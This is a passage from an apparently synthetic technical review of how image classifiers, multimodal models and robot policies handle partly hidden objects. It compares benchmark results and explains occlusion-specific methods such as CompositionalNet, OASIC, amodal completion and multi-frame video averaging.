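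These results strongly support general models. Swin-B had no special mechanism for occlusion and no fine-tuning on occluded images, but it lost only about two points more than people did. CompositionalNet, which has such a mechanism, had the lowest accuracy of all the models in both occlusion bands.

### Whether all models lose accuracy at the same rate

Kassaw and colleagues go further, claiming that as occlusion increases, every model's accuracy falls at about the same rate. They infer that accuracy on clear images predicts how models will rank on occluded ones, and that improving accuracy on clear images also improves it on occluded ones. The table above doesn't seem to fit these claims, since ViT-B loses 6 points and CompositionalNet loses 24. ViT-B is also 8 points behind VGG-16 on unobstructed objects but 6 points ahead on mostly hidden ones.

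The claim holds up much better on the full test set of about 26,400 images.

| | Not hidden | Up to 50% hidden | More than 50% hidden | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 89.4% | 76.0% | 59.7% | 29.7 |
| DeiT-B | 86.2% | 72.9% | 57.4% | 28.8 |
| ViT-B | 80.0% | 65.9% | 47.7% | 32.3 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 60.9% | 43.0% | 32.5 |
| CompositionalNet | 66.7% | 50.8% | 32.1% | 34.6 |

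All 14 combinations lose between 28.8 and 34.6 points. ViT-B lost only 6 points in the human comparison because it started low, scoring 67.4% on 184 unobstructed images against 80.0% on the unobstructed images in the full test set. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, and the smaller set should have been easier because it had no blurred or tiny images. Every other model's two scores are within five points of each other. The 67.4% therefore looks unreliable, and the small loss is poor evidence that ViT-B is unusually robust.

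The losses are similar only when measured in percentage points. Swin-B keeps about 67% of its accuracy when objects are mostly hidden, and CompositionalNet keeps about 48%, so the better model is also more robust by this measure. Swin-B looks less robust when measured by the growth in its error rate, which nearly quadruples, from 10.6% to 40.3%, while CompositionalNet's only doubles, from 33.3% to 67.9%. A company that buys Swin-B because it is wrong only one time in ten on clear images should expect about four mistakes in ten on images like the mostly hidden ones here. General progress has raised accuracy at every occlusion level but has barely reduced the number of points lost to occlusion.

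The study also cannot show that better accuracy on clear images causes better accuracy on hidden objects. The networks differ in age, structure and training, and any of these could affect both. Kassaw and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern they observed may not hold everywhere, and their own data contain an exception. When they covered up to half of an object with a black box, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 36.7%, while VGG-16 still reached 70.7% and DeiT-B stayed at 86.2%. ViT-B and DeiT-B have essentially the same structure and differ mainly in their training, so attention alone is evidently not enough to make a network ignore a missing region. ViT-B's results are also odd in the human comparison, so there may simply have been something wrong with that network.

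### Larger models and very small visible parts

IRUO's networks date from 2021 or earlier and were pretrained on fairly small datasets. *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 networks whose training datasets varied much more in size, with some containing 1.28 million images and others more than 100 million. Several networks had also learned from text, such as captions or hashtags. The networks were still classifiers that pick one label, unlike multimodal models, which answer questions in words.

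The researchers covered photographs with randomly placed discs that left between 7% and 100% of the image visible. Twenty-seven people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Several networks were more accurate than people on the occluded images. Most of these were trained on both images and text, but one was trained on more than 100 million images without text. Most networks trained on fewer images, and without text, lost accuracy steeply.

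Tousi and colleagues suggest that language helps a network infer the hidden parts of an object. The result for the large image-only network suggests that the amount of training data may matter instead. Either explanation would support using general models, since neither captions nor larger training sets are specific to occlusion.

Many image-only networks tended to answer "clock" or "bottle" whatever the picture showed, probably because these objects have shapes like the discs. This is another case of an occluder adding misleading patterns. The best networks trained with text made errors more like people's, such as confusing a truck with a car, but their patterns of confusion matched people's only about half as well as people's matched one another's.

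The comparison favours the networks because a fifth of a second gives people little time to study a puzzling image, while a network always completes its full calculation. As far as the published procedure shows, the volunteers in IRUO had no such limit, and they stayed slightly ahead of Swin-B. Discs scattered over a photograph are also simpler than real occluders, which have their own textures. The result shows that general models can do well when very little of an object is visible, but not that they would outperform an attentive person looking at a heap of products.

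### Fences, leaves and grids

General models have a clearer weakness with diffuse occlusion. Kassaw and colleagues define an occluder's diffuseness as the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that lie outside the occluder. This value is high for a fine grid and low for a solid box, where most pixels lie next to other pixels of the box.

The first experiment compared Swin-B with people on objects covered by solid gray boxes, straight lines and grids, or slanting lines and grids. With solid boxes, the gap was minimal at high occlusion levels. With lines and grids, it was much larger, at about nine points when 70–90% of the object was hidden.

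A second experiment covered 25%, 50% or 75% of each image with a regular pattern of gray squares and, at each level, varied the squares' width from 1 to 16 pixels. Relative to people, Swin-B lost more accuracy with squares of 4 pixels or less than with squares of 8 pixels or more. With 16-pixel squares, the difference between Swin-B and people was minimal.

Kassaw and colleagues think the patches are the reason. When a checkerboard hides half of an image from a transformer with 16-pixel patches, squares that are also 16 pixels wide and line up with the patches leave half of them completely clear, and attention can concentrate on those. If the squares are 1 pixel wide, every patch is half gray, so attention has no clear patches to favour. Attention maps from ViT-B fit this explanation, since the weight on visible parts of the object decreased as the squares became smaller. The explanation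 fits Swin-B less well. Its patches are typically 4 pixels wide, and squares of that size could match them exactly but still did harm, perhaps because Swin-B merges neighbouring patches in later layers.

Each experiment used only five people and 250 images. If the first experiment's images were split evenly across the three kinds of occluder and four occlusion levels, each combination had about 20 images, so a difference of nine percentage points is about two images. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size because it was the same in both experiments.

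There is some further evidence that general models leave room for improvement on occluded images. Kassaw (2025), in *Visual Recognition Models for Scenes of Partial Object Occlusion*, added a small component to a vision transformer to filter out diffuse occlusion, which improved accuracy on such images with little extra computation. For a camera that watches animals through a wire fence, testing a model on images taken through that fence would be more useful than knowing that it ranks highly on clear images.

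### Multimodal models and questions about hidden parts

If general progress is the remedy, multimodal models should be a good test, since they combine large vision networks with broad knowledge of the world. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 22 multimodal models on O-Bench, a set of 4,588 multiple-choice questions about 1,365 images. To make the images, they took photographs of objects in full view and used an image generator to add a plausible object, often in front of the first. The original photographs showed exactly what was hidden.

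The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62.2 on average over the five tasks, against 89.6 for people. Random guessing would give 35.

| Task | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is one named object partly hidden by another? | 50.0% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Is a named object partly hidden at all? | 50.0% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| Which description fits the whole object? | 25.0% | 66.3% | 91.3% |
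| Reasoning about the whole object, such as the number of tyres on a truck | 25.0% | 51.1% | 84.0% |
| What percentage of the object is hidden? | 25.0% | 32.5% | 79.0% |

None of these tasks requires the model to name an object. The question usually names it, as in "Is the bottle partially occluded?", and Liu and colleagues removed images in which the object was too hidden to recognise. A model could identify every truck in O-Bench and still fail to work out how many tyres are behind the wall. A low score on these tasks is therefore compatible with the high accuracy of general models in IRUO, where a model can recognise a tiger from its face without working out how many legs are hidden.

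The tasks also differ in practical importance. Few users need to know whether 12% or 17% of a van is hidden, and this task lowers the models' average considerably. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro would average 69.7% and people 92.3%, which is still a large gap. Recognizing that an object is partly hidden at all has more obvious uses, because a system could handle such objects with extra caution. Many models did little better than guessing on this task. They tended to answer that the object was complete, and half of them did so for a partly covered bottle.

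On the task of describing the whole object, the average accuracy of all 22 models fell from 57.3% when less than 20% of the object was hidden to 36.8% when at least 40% was. Liu and colleagues don't give human accuracy by occlusion level for this task, so it is unclear how much of the loss a better model could avoid.

Larger models did better only up to a point. In the InternVL3 family, the score rose from 46.0 with 14 billion parameters to 51.2 with 38 billion, but was 51.0 with 78 billion. Qwen2.5-VL models scored 48.3 with 32 billion parameters and 47.1 with 72 billion. InternVL3's rise coincided with an increase in the vision component from 300 million to 6 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues suspect that the vision component limits performance, in which case a larger language component would add little, but they did not vary the two separately.

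Extended reasoning before answering raised scores by about five points in each of the three models where the researchers could switch it on and off. Claude 4 Opus, for instance, went from 46.0 to 51.2. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.5 without extended reasoning, higher than either of the other two models scored with it. Extra reasoning seems to help a model use the information it has taken from the image, but it cannot make up for details the model missed.

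The human benchmark comes from only three volunteers, who each answered a separate set of 500 questions, so it is impossible to tell whether a higher-scoring volunteer was better or had easier questions. The 27-point gap is too large to dismiss for this reason, but the exact human score is uncertain.

O-Bench's results also come from models of mid-2025, and there are no known results for models released in 2026, on O-Bench or a direct successor. The score of 62.2 may therefore not be the current limit, and the levelling-off within two older model families is weak evidence about newer ones with different training.

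### Counting what a box hides

*CAPTURE* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can count objects when some are completely hidden. It uses photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as bread rolls in rows, with a black box covering part of each pattern. The model must give the total number of objects, assuming that the pattern continues behind the box. The benchmark has 924 real photographs and 1,250 simple drawings.

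The researchers measured the error by dividing the difference between the true count $t$ and the model's count $m$ by their sum, and averaging over the images:

$$\text{error in \%} = 100 \times \text{average of } \frac{|t - m|}{t + m}$$

GPT-4o answered 16 for one picture with 20 bread rolls. Its error is about 11%, which is the difference (4) divided by the sum (36).

On the real photographs, four multimodal models had an average error of 27.4% with the box. On 100 of these images, three students had an error of 3.8%, against 26.8% for the models. Most of the models' error came from counting itself, since their average error across all the photographs was already 21.1% without a box. Occlusion added 6.3 points on average, and only 1.4 for GPT-4o, the best of the four.

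A further experiment helps to separate the two problems. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the positions of all visible objects as text, its error fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. When they also gave it the positions of the hidden objects, so that it only had to count the entries in a list, the error fell to 2.9%. This second drop roughly measures the difficulty of continuing the pattern. The first drop was nearly as large, so GPT-4o had about as much trouble counting the visible objects as it did with the hidden ones.

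CountGD, a specialised counting program, can count only visible objects. Even so, on the 149 photographs suitable for testing it, its error with the box was 10.3%, lower than that of any of the multimodal models. This is further evidence that a better general model would have to count well before it could help a warehouse count partly hidden stock.

Pothiraj and colleagues cite IRUO as evidence that multimodal models already recognise single occluded objects well. But IRUO tested only classifiers, and the networks trained with text in the study by Tousi and colleagues were classifiers too. Neither study tested the claim, though it may well be true of current multimodal models.

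### Robot control

A robot needs more than an object's name because it has to reach for the object. *LIBERO-Occ* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction such as "open the top drawer and put the bowl inside" and produce the robot's movements. The study added obstructing objects to a standard set of simulated tasks to make 2,000 new versions, and confirmed that each was still possible by checking that a recorded demonstration succeeded. The occlusion was severe in many versions. In the group of tasks that tests a robot on different objects, more than 57% of the target was hidden in three quarters of the cases.

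The table gives average success rates for five existing models that received only the view from a fixed camera.

| Model | Clear scenes | Occluded scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8% | 48.0% |
| OpenVLA | 92.7% | 40.7% |
| π-0.5 | 90.0% | 40.6% |
| π-0 | 89.3% | 49.3% |
| UniVLA | 88.3% | 57.1% |

UniVLA had the lowest success rate on clear scenes and the highest on occluded ones, which is the clearest evidence that performance on clear images is not enough to predict performance under occlusion. The losses ranged from 31 to 52 points. But there were only five models, and their success rates on clear scenes were within 7.5 points of one another, so small differences in training can easily change their order. IRUO is a better test of whether large improvements carry over to occluded images, because accuracy on clear images ranged from 67% to 89%.

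A robot's task also differs from a classifier's. A classifier can name a mug from its handle, but a robot has to know where the rest of the mug is to grip it. Li and colleagues' results reflect this difference. UniVLA succeeded in 82% of tasks when the place to put an object was hidden, which allows some imprecision, but in only 48% when the object to be picked up was hidden. Some failures may not involve vision. The check with the recorded demonstration proves only that one path was free, and a robot that took another path could have hit the added object.

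Li and colleagues also built a model that generates an image of the scene as a camera on the robot's wrist might show it, then plans its movements from both images. It succeeded in 65.1% of the occluded tasks, eight points more than UniVLA, whose components it builds on. When a real wrist camera image replaced the generated one, it succeeded in 74.0%. The existing models gained even more from a real wrist camera, between 22 and 46 points on occluded scenes, compared with 2 to 8 points on clear ones. All the tests were run in simulation, without the noise of real sensors. Still, in these tests a second view of the object raised success rates far more than switching from one general model to another.

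## Methods built specifically for occlusion

General models have no special mechanism for handling occlusion, and all those tested in IRUO lost accuracy as more of the object was hidden. Researchers who build specialised methods doubt that further ordinary training will recover this loss, because no collection of pictures can show every way of hiding an object. If an object has 16 recognisable parts and each can be visible or hidden, there are 65,536 combinations, and each can arise from many different occluders. Zhu and colleagues used this argument to justify training only on unobstructed pictures and designing the model to handle occlusion.

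Engineers can build knowledge about occlusion into the training images, the network's structure, or a step that cleans up or completes an image before classification. These approaches differ in how much computation they need at run time and in what they assume about the occluder. The assumptions need closer scrutiny because a camera in daily use will eventually record an occluder that nobody planned for.

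### Training on damaged images

The simplest approach is to leave the network as it is and hide parts of some training pictures. Cutout (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) covers a random square of each picture with plain gray and keeps the label the same. Hide-and-Seek, also from 2017, hides random regions across the picture. When a cat's face is hidden, the network can lower its training error only by learning to recognise the cat from its other parts.

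CutMix, from 2019, replaces a rectangle of one picture with a piece of another and changes the label to match. If $\lambda$ is the share of the first picture that remains, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the two labels, the network trains towards

$$y = \lambda\, y_A + (1-\lambda)\, y_B$$

When a piece of a dog picture covers 30% of a cat picture, the training target is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The pasted piece has its own edges and texture, so the network trains on misleading patterns as well as missing evidence.

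These labels can be wrong. A Cutout square may hide the entire cat, but the network is still trained to answer "cat" confidently. A CutMix piece may show only the lawn around the dog, but the target still includes 0.3 for "dog". TransMix, a later variant, reduces the second problem by using a transformer's attention to weight the labels, rather than area alone. CutMix also rewards the network for naming the occluder. If a suitcase hides 70% of a cat and "suitcase" is one of the labels, the CutMix rule assigns 0.7 to "suitcase", even if the user only wants to know about the cat.

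Covering parts of the training pictures helped an older network recognize partly hidden vehicles. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, VGG-16 trained on unobstructed photographs of vehicles correctly classified 63.0% of real photographs with 60–80% of the vehicle hidden. Cutout raised this to 75.3%. The stronger CutPaste, which puts objects, textures, noise and white patches over the training pictures, raised it to 80.8%. This band had only 73 test images, so the network got nine more right with Cutout and 13 more with CutPaste.

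The results for newer networks are mixed. Kassaw and colleagues fine-tuned three of them with and without CutMix. The table shows how much CutMix changed accuracy, in percentage points, on the images that their volunteers also labelled.

| Network | Not hidden | Up to 50% hidden | More than 50% hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNeXt-50 (convolutional) | −2.7 | −5.4 | −3.8 |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | +4.4 | +4.9 | +1.1 |
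| Swin-B (transformer) | +1.1 | −1.1 | +1.1 |

Each occlusion level has only 184 images, so 1.1 points is two images, and CutMix had no clear effect on Swin-B. DeiT-B gained most when little or nothing was hidden, which looks more like a general improvement than better handling of occlusion. As Kassaw and colleagues point out, standard training for modern networks already commonly includes CutMix, so adding it again during fine-tuning may do little.

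Kassaw and colleagues did not test training with pasted occluders in IRUO, because they took earlier work as evidence that training on occluded images doesn't help. But in one of the works they cite, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, CutPaste raised VGG-16's score on mostly hidden vehicles by almost 18 points. The general models in IRUO might therefore have done better if they had been trained on some occluded images.

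A network trained on damaged pictures takes no more computation to run than any other. Training takes longer, though. CutPaste, for example, made the training set five times as large. The main weakness of this approach is that it assumes the damage in training resembles the damage in use. The longer version of *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* gives results for a ResNeXt network that its developers trained with Cutout on 25 classes of everyday pictures. It was right 98.6% of the time on unobstructed objects, but only 20.7% of the time when pasted objects hid 60–80% of the object. The paper has no results for a ResNeXt trained without Cutout, so the size of Cutout's contribution is unknown, but training with gray squares was clearly not enough for occluders with their own texture.

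### Recognising an object from its parts

Part-based models use the fact that hiding some parts of an object doesn't move the others. Two tail lights with a licence plate between them suggest a car even if a bush hides everything else. Zhu and colleagues argued for such models in 2019 using a test of extreme occlusion, in which two to four unrelated objects, such as animals and furniture, partly covered each of 500 vehicles. The accuracy of VGG-16, the best of the ordinary networks they tried, fell from 94.7% on the original pictures to 62.6% on the occluded ones.

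Their own model worked in two stages. It first used small patterns in the image as votes for parts such as wheels, then used the parts and their positions as votes for a type of vehicle. It classified 67.0% of the 500 images correctly, 22 more images than VGG-16 but well below human accuracy. It also needed training pictures in which people had marked 113 types of part.

CompositionalNet, which came from the same research group a year later, learns its parts without such marks. An ordinary network first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, with one vector $f_p$ for each position $p$. A clustering program has already grouped the feature vectors of the training pictures around $K$ typical patterns, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$, many of which correspond to recognisable details such as the top of a bicycle wheel. All vectors have length 1, and the match between a position and a pattern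 is

$$p(f_p \mid \mu_k) = \frac{e^{\sigma\, \mu_k \cdot f_p}}{Z}$$

where $\sigma$ and $Z$ are constants. The match is best when the two vectors point in the same direction.

For each label, the model also learns how often each pattern occurs at each position. It does this separately for four typical viewpoints, because a car looks different from the front and from the side. If $\alpha_{p,k}$ is the weight of pattern $k$ at position $p$, the object model's explanation of that position has the likelihood

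$$E_p = \sum_k \alpha_{p,k}\; p(f_p \mid \mu_k)$$

The occluder model has the same form, but its weights $\beta_k$ are the same at every position, since an occluder's parts can be anywhere:

$$O_p = \sum_k \beta_k\; p(f_p \mid \mu_k)$$

CompositionalNet has five occluder models, learned from random pictures without any of the objects in question, and uses whichever fits best. At each position, it then keeps the better of the two explanations. With a fixed prior probability $\pi$ that a position is hidden, the likelihood of the whole picture for a given label and viewpoint is

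$$\prod_p \max\bigl\{(1-\pi)\,E_p,\; \pi\, O_p\bigr\}$$

The label and viewpoint with the highest value win. (The implementation adds up scores over the positions in a single pass through the network.)

Suppose a picture has four positions, two showing a car and two showing a bush in front of it. The car model gives likelihoods of 0.8 for each visible car position and 0.01 for each bush position. The bus model fits nothing well and gives 0.1 everywhere. Without an occluder model, the products are 0.000064 for the car and 0.0001 for the bus, so "bus" wins because the two bush positions lower the car's score so much. Now suppose an occluder model gives 0.1 for each car position and 0.2 for each bush position, and $\pi$ is 0.5, so that the prior affects both labels equally and can be left out. The car's product becomes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0256 and the bus's becomes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2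 = 0.0004, so "car" wins.

The method also maps where the occluder seems to be, though less accurately for real objects than for plain white patches. The network's robustness also depends on two extra terms used in training, which keep the patterns and their positions close to those in the training pictures. When the developers removed both terms from a version built on ResNeXt, its average accuracy on artificially hidden vehicles fell from 94.1% to 84.4%, close to plain ResNeXt's 83.4%.

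The next table combines figures from the two versions of *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*. It gives accuracy on the 73 real photographs in which 60–80% of the vehicle is hidden, for models trained only on unobstructed pictures and for models also trained with CutPaste.

| Network | Unobstructed pictures only | With CutPaste |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 63.0% | 80.8% |
| CompositionalNet on VGG-16 | 86.3% | 90.4% |
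| ResNeXt | 73.9% | 89.0% |
| CompositionalNet on ResNeXt | 91.8% | 91.8% |

When the training images contained no hidden objects, the part-based structure raised ResNeXt's score by about 18 points, or 13 images. With CutPaste, the advantage was two images. Pasting occluders into the training images therefore brought most of the benefit without a special network, but this approach requires collecting or imitating the likely occluders. CompositionalNet is more attractive when nobody knows what the occluders will be.

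These results are from 2020, and CompositionalNet later came last in IRUO. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that this is because IRUO's data are harder, since they cover a much wider range of objects and scenes than the vehicle pictures. The developers' own larger experiments support this. With 25 classes and 60–80% of the object hidden, CompositionalNet scored 31.3%, about 11 points more than ResNeXt with Cutout. With 100 classes, its best version scored 16.0%, against 10.5% for ResNeXt, but was about three points worse on unobstructed objects. The developers expected articulated objects such as animals, which are common in IRUO, to need further work. A model that looks for each part in roughly the same place, from one of four viewpoints, suits a bus better than a cat that may be curled up.

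CompositionalNet may also have done worse because it used an older backbone, the ordinary network that supplies its features. On real photographs of vehicles, a version built on ResNeXt averaged 94.8% across the occlusion levels, compared with 90.3% for a similar version built on VGG-16. This could explain some of the gap between CompositionalNet and Swin-B in IRUO. It can't explain why plain VGG-16 also did better than CompositionalNet, because VGG-16 is the oldest backbone the developers tried. A part-based head on a modern transformer would test the idea more fairly.

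CompositionalNet needs only one pass, so running it takes modest compute. Training a version that also locates objects took three hours on four graphics cards. The model doesn't need information about the occluder in advance, but it assumes that the occluder looks different from the part it hides. A cat behind another cat violates this assumption, because the fur in front fits the object model.

A cruder way to use parts is to train separate detectors for them. In *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022) trained three copies of a small detector on street photographs, one to find whole pedestrians, one upper halves and one lower halves. They then pasted an image of a cardboard box over each pedestrian's upper body. The lower-body detector was more confident than the whole-body one in 60% of these samples, and they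 suggest consulting it when the main detector is unsure.

The higher confidence did not come with better detection. Mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed objects and false detections, was 0.791 for the whole-body detector and 0.787 for the lower-body one. The lower-body detector had scored 0.845 without the box, so the box lowered its score even though the legs were still in view. Running three detectors also takes about three times as much computation as running one, and the method helps only if the occluder leaves one half of the body mostly free.

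### Finding and masking the occluder

OASIC, by Gijzen and colleagues, finds the occluder and paints it gray before classifying the image, because their tests on cars had shown that foliage and rubble harm classification more than a gray patch of the same size. It then chooses a classifier trained on images with about the same amount of gray.

1. Engineers store the features of one unobstructed picture for each of the 196 types of car.
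2. For a new picture, AnomalyDINO, an existing program for finding visual defects, compares each small patch with the stored ones. It produces an anomaly map $A$ with a score between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A high score means that nothing similar appears in the stored pictures.
3. A standard procedure called Otsu's method chooses a threshold for this picture and splits the pixels into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group.
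4. The program paints the high-scoring pixels a uniform mid-gray.
5. It estimates the severity of the occlusion, $\hat{s}$, as the average anomaly score over the whole picture.
6. It passes the masked picture to one of eleven classifiers. Their training pictures had random gray areas over at most 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the image, and the program picks the classifier whose maximum is closest to $\hat{s}$.

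Otsu's method tries every threshold $t$ and keeps the one that maximises

$$\omega_0(t)\,\omega_1(t)\,\bigl[\mu_0(t)-\mu_1(t)\bigr]^2$$

where $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ are the shares of pixels in the two groups and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ their average scores. The value is high when both groups are large and their averages far apart.

Suppose leaves hide 60% of a picture and have an anomaly score of 0.8, while the other pixels score 0.1. The threshold falls between the two scores, so the program paints the leaves gray. The estimated severity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, so the program picks the classifier trained on up to 50% gray. The true share is 60%, but a neighbouring classifier should do nearly as well. Gijzen and colleagues found that each classifier does best near the top of its training range and gets gradually worse on either side, which is why they keep eleven.

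The tests of OASIC used Stanford Cars pictures with foliage, smoke and rubble pasted on. OASIC's area under the curve of accuracy against occlusion level was 18.5 points higher than that of a classifier trained on cars behind foliage without masking, and 23.7 points higher than that of one trained only on unobstructed cars. Training on foliage without masking therefore added only 5.2 points. All the classifiers started from DINOv2, a strong general model, so these gains came on top of those from general progress.

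The masking step works worst when most of the picture is hidden. The next table shows how well AnomalyDINO separates hidden from visible pixels. Each figure is the percentage chance that a random hidden pixel has a higher anomaly score than a random visible one, so guessing would give 50.

| Share of the image hidden | Foliage | Smoke | Rubble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 95.6 | 94.5 | 94.4 |
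| 40% | 93.0 | 91.8 | 90.3 |
| 60% | 86.8 | 87.8 | 82.3 |
| 80% | 66.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 |

With 80% of the car hidden behind rubble, the map is not much better than guessing. A transformer mixes information between patches, so a small visible piece of car may end up with features like those of the rubble around it. Average precision, another measure in the study, stays between 84 and 92 at this level, but guessing would give about 80 because 80% of the pixels are hidden. A poor map matters here because a mask that hides part of the last visible fifth of the car removes evidence the classifier needs. OASIC still had the highest accuracy of the tested methods at every level, so even poor masks seem to have helped on balance.

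Knowing what the occluder is can help. OVSeg, a program that finds whatever a user names, scored 73.9 at 80% occlusion when the occluder was foliage and the researchers gave it the word "vegetation", compared with 66.8 for AnomalyDINO. With smoke or rubble, OVSeg scored close to chance at every occlusion level.

OASIC needs one extra pass for the anomaly map, and engineers have to train and store eleven classifiers. It isn't limited to a particular kind of occluder, but it relies on the occluder looking unlike the stored pictures. In a car park, the object blocking a car is usually another car, and the tests included no such case. OASIC may also treat a roof box or bright lettering on a van as an occluder. Otsu's method divides the pixels into two groups even when nothing is in the way, so the program may paint over part of a fully visible car.

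### Reconstructing the hidden part

Programs for amodal completion replace the occluder with a picture of what might be behind it. In principle, an ordinary classifier can then work with a complete object. pix2gestalt (2024) uses a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained further on artificial examples of partly hidden objects. The user marks the visible part of an object in a picture, and the program generates the whole object in one run.

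Yun and Yang (2026), in *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion*, argue that existing methods for completing partly hidden objects lack knowledge of what should be there. In one of their examples, these methods could not tell from the scene whether a half-hidden person was sitting or standing. Their system, AmodalCG, gets this knowledge from multimodal models. It first identifies which neighbouring objects lie in front of the target. A small multimodal model then names the target and decides whether much of it is missing. If so, GPT-4o estimates three possible outlines for the whole object, from tight to generous, and writes a short description of the hidden part. Stable Diffusion fills in the tightest outline. If the new object touches its edge, AmodalCG treats the object as incomplete and tries the next size.

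Completion helps a classifier. Yun and Yang used CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text labels, to recognise hidden objects from 80 categories before and after completion.

| | Visible part in one piece | Visible part in several pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No completion | 34.0% | 21.1% |
| pix2gestalt | 43.4% | 31.2% |
| AmodalCG | 45.1% | 40.0% |

Another test compared the shapes of completed objects with reference shapes, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover together. For objects more than half hidden, AmodalCG scored about ten points higher than the best earlier method on two collections of photographs, but only three points higher on a third. In the first two, people had drawn the hidden outlines by hand, so the reference was itself a guess. The third took its outlines from three-dimensional scans, which contain a little noise but record the actual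 shape. AmodalCG's larger leads may partly reflect agreement with what people expect to be behind an occluder.

Most of the improvement in shape came from the size estimate. On one collection, the size estimate raised the score from 74.8 to 85.6, and adding the written description didn't raise it further. The description improved recognition, but by at most one point.

A completed picture looks like evidence, although the program has made up the hidden half. Information theory sets a limit here. Let $X$ be the true object, $V$ the picture of its visible part, and $R$ the reconstruction. Apart from general knowledge and chance, the program has only $V$ to work from, and therefore

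$$I(X;R) \le I(X;V)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The reconstruction can't reveal more about this particular object than the visible part did. It can still raise accuracy because it puts the information into a form that CLIP handles better, and because it brings in general knowledge that CLIP may lack. In AmodalCG, some of the gain may come from the small multimodal model, which names the object before the generator paints anything. If it says "bear", Stable Diffusion paints a bear, and CLIP then recognises one.

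Completing a partly hidden object can make a classifier overconfident. In the earlier example of a front wheel that could belong to a mountain bike or a unicycle, a completion program might paint a mountain bike every time. A classifier that receives the finished picture could then report "mountain bike" with a confidence of 0.99 but be wrong in three cases out of ten, when the original picture justified a confidence of only 0.7. Yun and Yang show that such inventions occur, citing a case in which GPT-4o described a half-hidden woman as holding a microphone although the picture contained none. Any later program that counts microphones would include it.

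Running AmodalCG can require a segmentation program, a program for depth order, a small multimodal model, two calls to GPT-4o and up to three runs of Stable Diffusion. The small model is supposed to avoid the expensive calls when little is missing, but it skipped them for only 35–49% of slightly hidden objects. The delay may be acceptable for editing photographs or checking a warehouse shelf, but hardly for a car that has to brake. Both programs also assume that something has already found the object and marked its visible part, so they can't help with a pedestrian the detector missed. Completion seems better suited to planning than to labelling, for instance when a robot needs a reasonable guess about the hidden side of a mug.

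### Recovering an object from video

A moving object behind leaves shows different pieces of itself from one moment to the next. Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026), in *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, combine these pieces instead of inventing the missing ones. Their program shifts the frames so that the object stays in the same place, and then averages them. If the object moves by $\alpha$ pixels sideways and $\beta$ pixels vertically per frame, the average of $T$ frames, lined up with a reference frame $r$, is

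$$\hat{I}(u,v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t\bigl(u+(t-r)\alpha,\; v+(t-r)\beta\bigr)$$

where $I_t(u,v)$ is the brightness of frame $t$ at position $(u,v)$. With the right shift, the object's light and dark areas line up while the leaves blur. The program doesn't know the object's speed, so it searches for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that give the highest contrast, measured as the variance of brightness in a small window. A penalty on $\beta$ favours sideways motion, which is typical of people and vehicles.

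The main test used 300 artificial sequences at six occlusion levels, averaging about 25 frames each. CLIP had to choose among 24 labels. At the highest level, about 90% of the object was hidden in any one frame, but the frames together showed 84% of it. CLIP was right 2.0% of the time from a single frame and 70.0% of the time from the averaged picture. If the six levels had equal numbers of sequences, these rates correspond to 1 and 35 correct answers out of 50. At the lower levels, CLIP was always right with the averaged picture but failed with single frames once more than about 30% of the object was hidden.

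Every sequence showed the same cartoon ape. A classifier that labelled any blurry picture "ape" would have scored 100%, and without other objects the test could not rule this out. The simulated leaves were triangles of uniform gray, without the texture that made real foliage so harmful in the OASIC tests. The ape kept its shape and moved at a constant speed, as the method assumes. The 70% therefore shows what is possible under favourable conditions.

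Four real clips give a first impression of how the program performs in less favourable conditions. In a park, it recovered an image of a person walking behind foliage from 20 frames, and CLIP ranked "human figure" first. It also produced recognisable pictures of people in two forest clips, but the researchers had to place the window by hand in the one with a moving camera. The fourth clip showed a car behind a garden fence. The evenly spaced slats lined up with one another at several wrong speeds, and the program chose one of them, although a different speed gave a better picture of the car.

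The extra frames are real observations, so the limit on reconstructions from a single picture doesn't apply. Together, the frames can contain much more information about the object than any one of them. Pflugfelder and colleagues also left machine learning out of the reconstruction to reduce the risk of hallucinated details. The program contains no information about what a person or car should look like, so it can't add one to the picture. A wrong speed can still produce a misleading picture, as it did behind the fence.

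The method needs little computation compared with an image generator, but the camera has to collect 20 to 30 frames, which takes about a second at 25 frames per second. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in that time. The occluder must have gaps, and different parts of the object must pass behind them, so the method does not work when a parked van hides the object. With a fixed camera, the program also has to exclude speeds near zero, because the motionless background would otherwise produce the highest contrast. It therefore cannot recover a person standing still behind a hedge.

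## Estimating and calibrating a model's uncertainty

Every recognition method described so far fails on some images, so people and programs that act on a model's answers need an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong.

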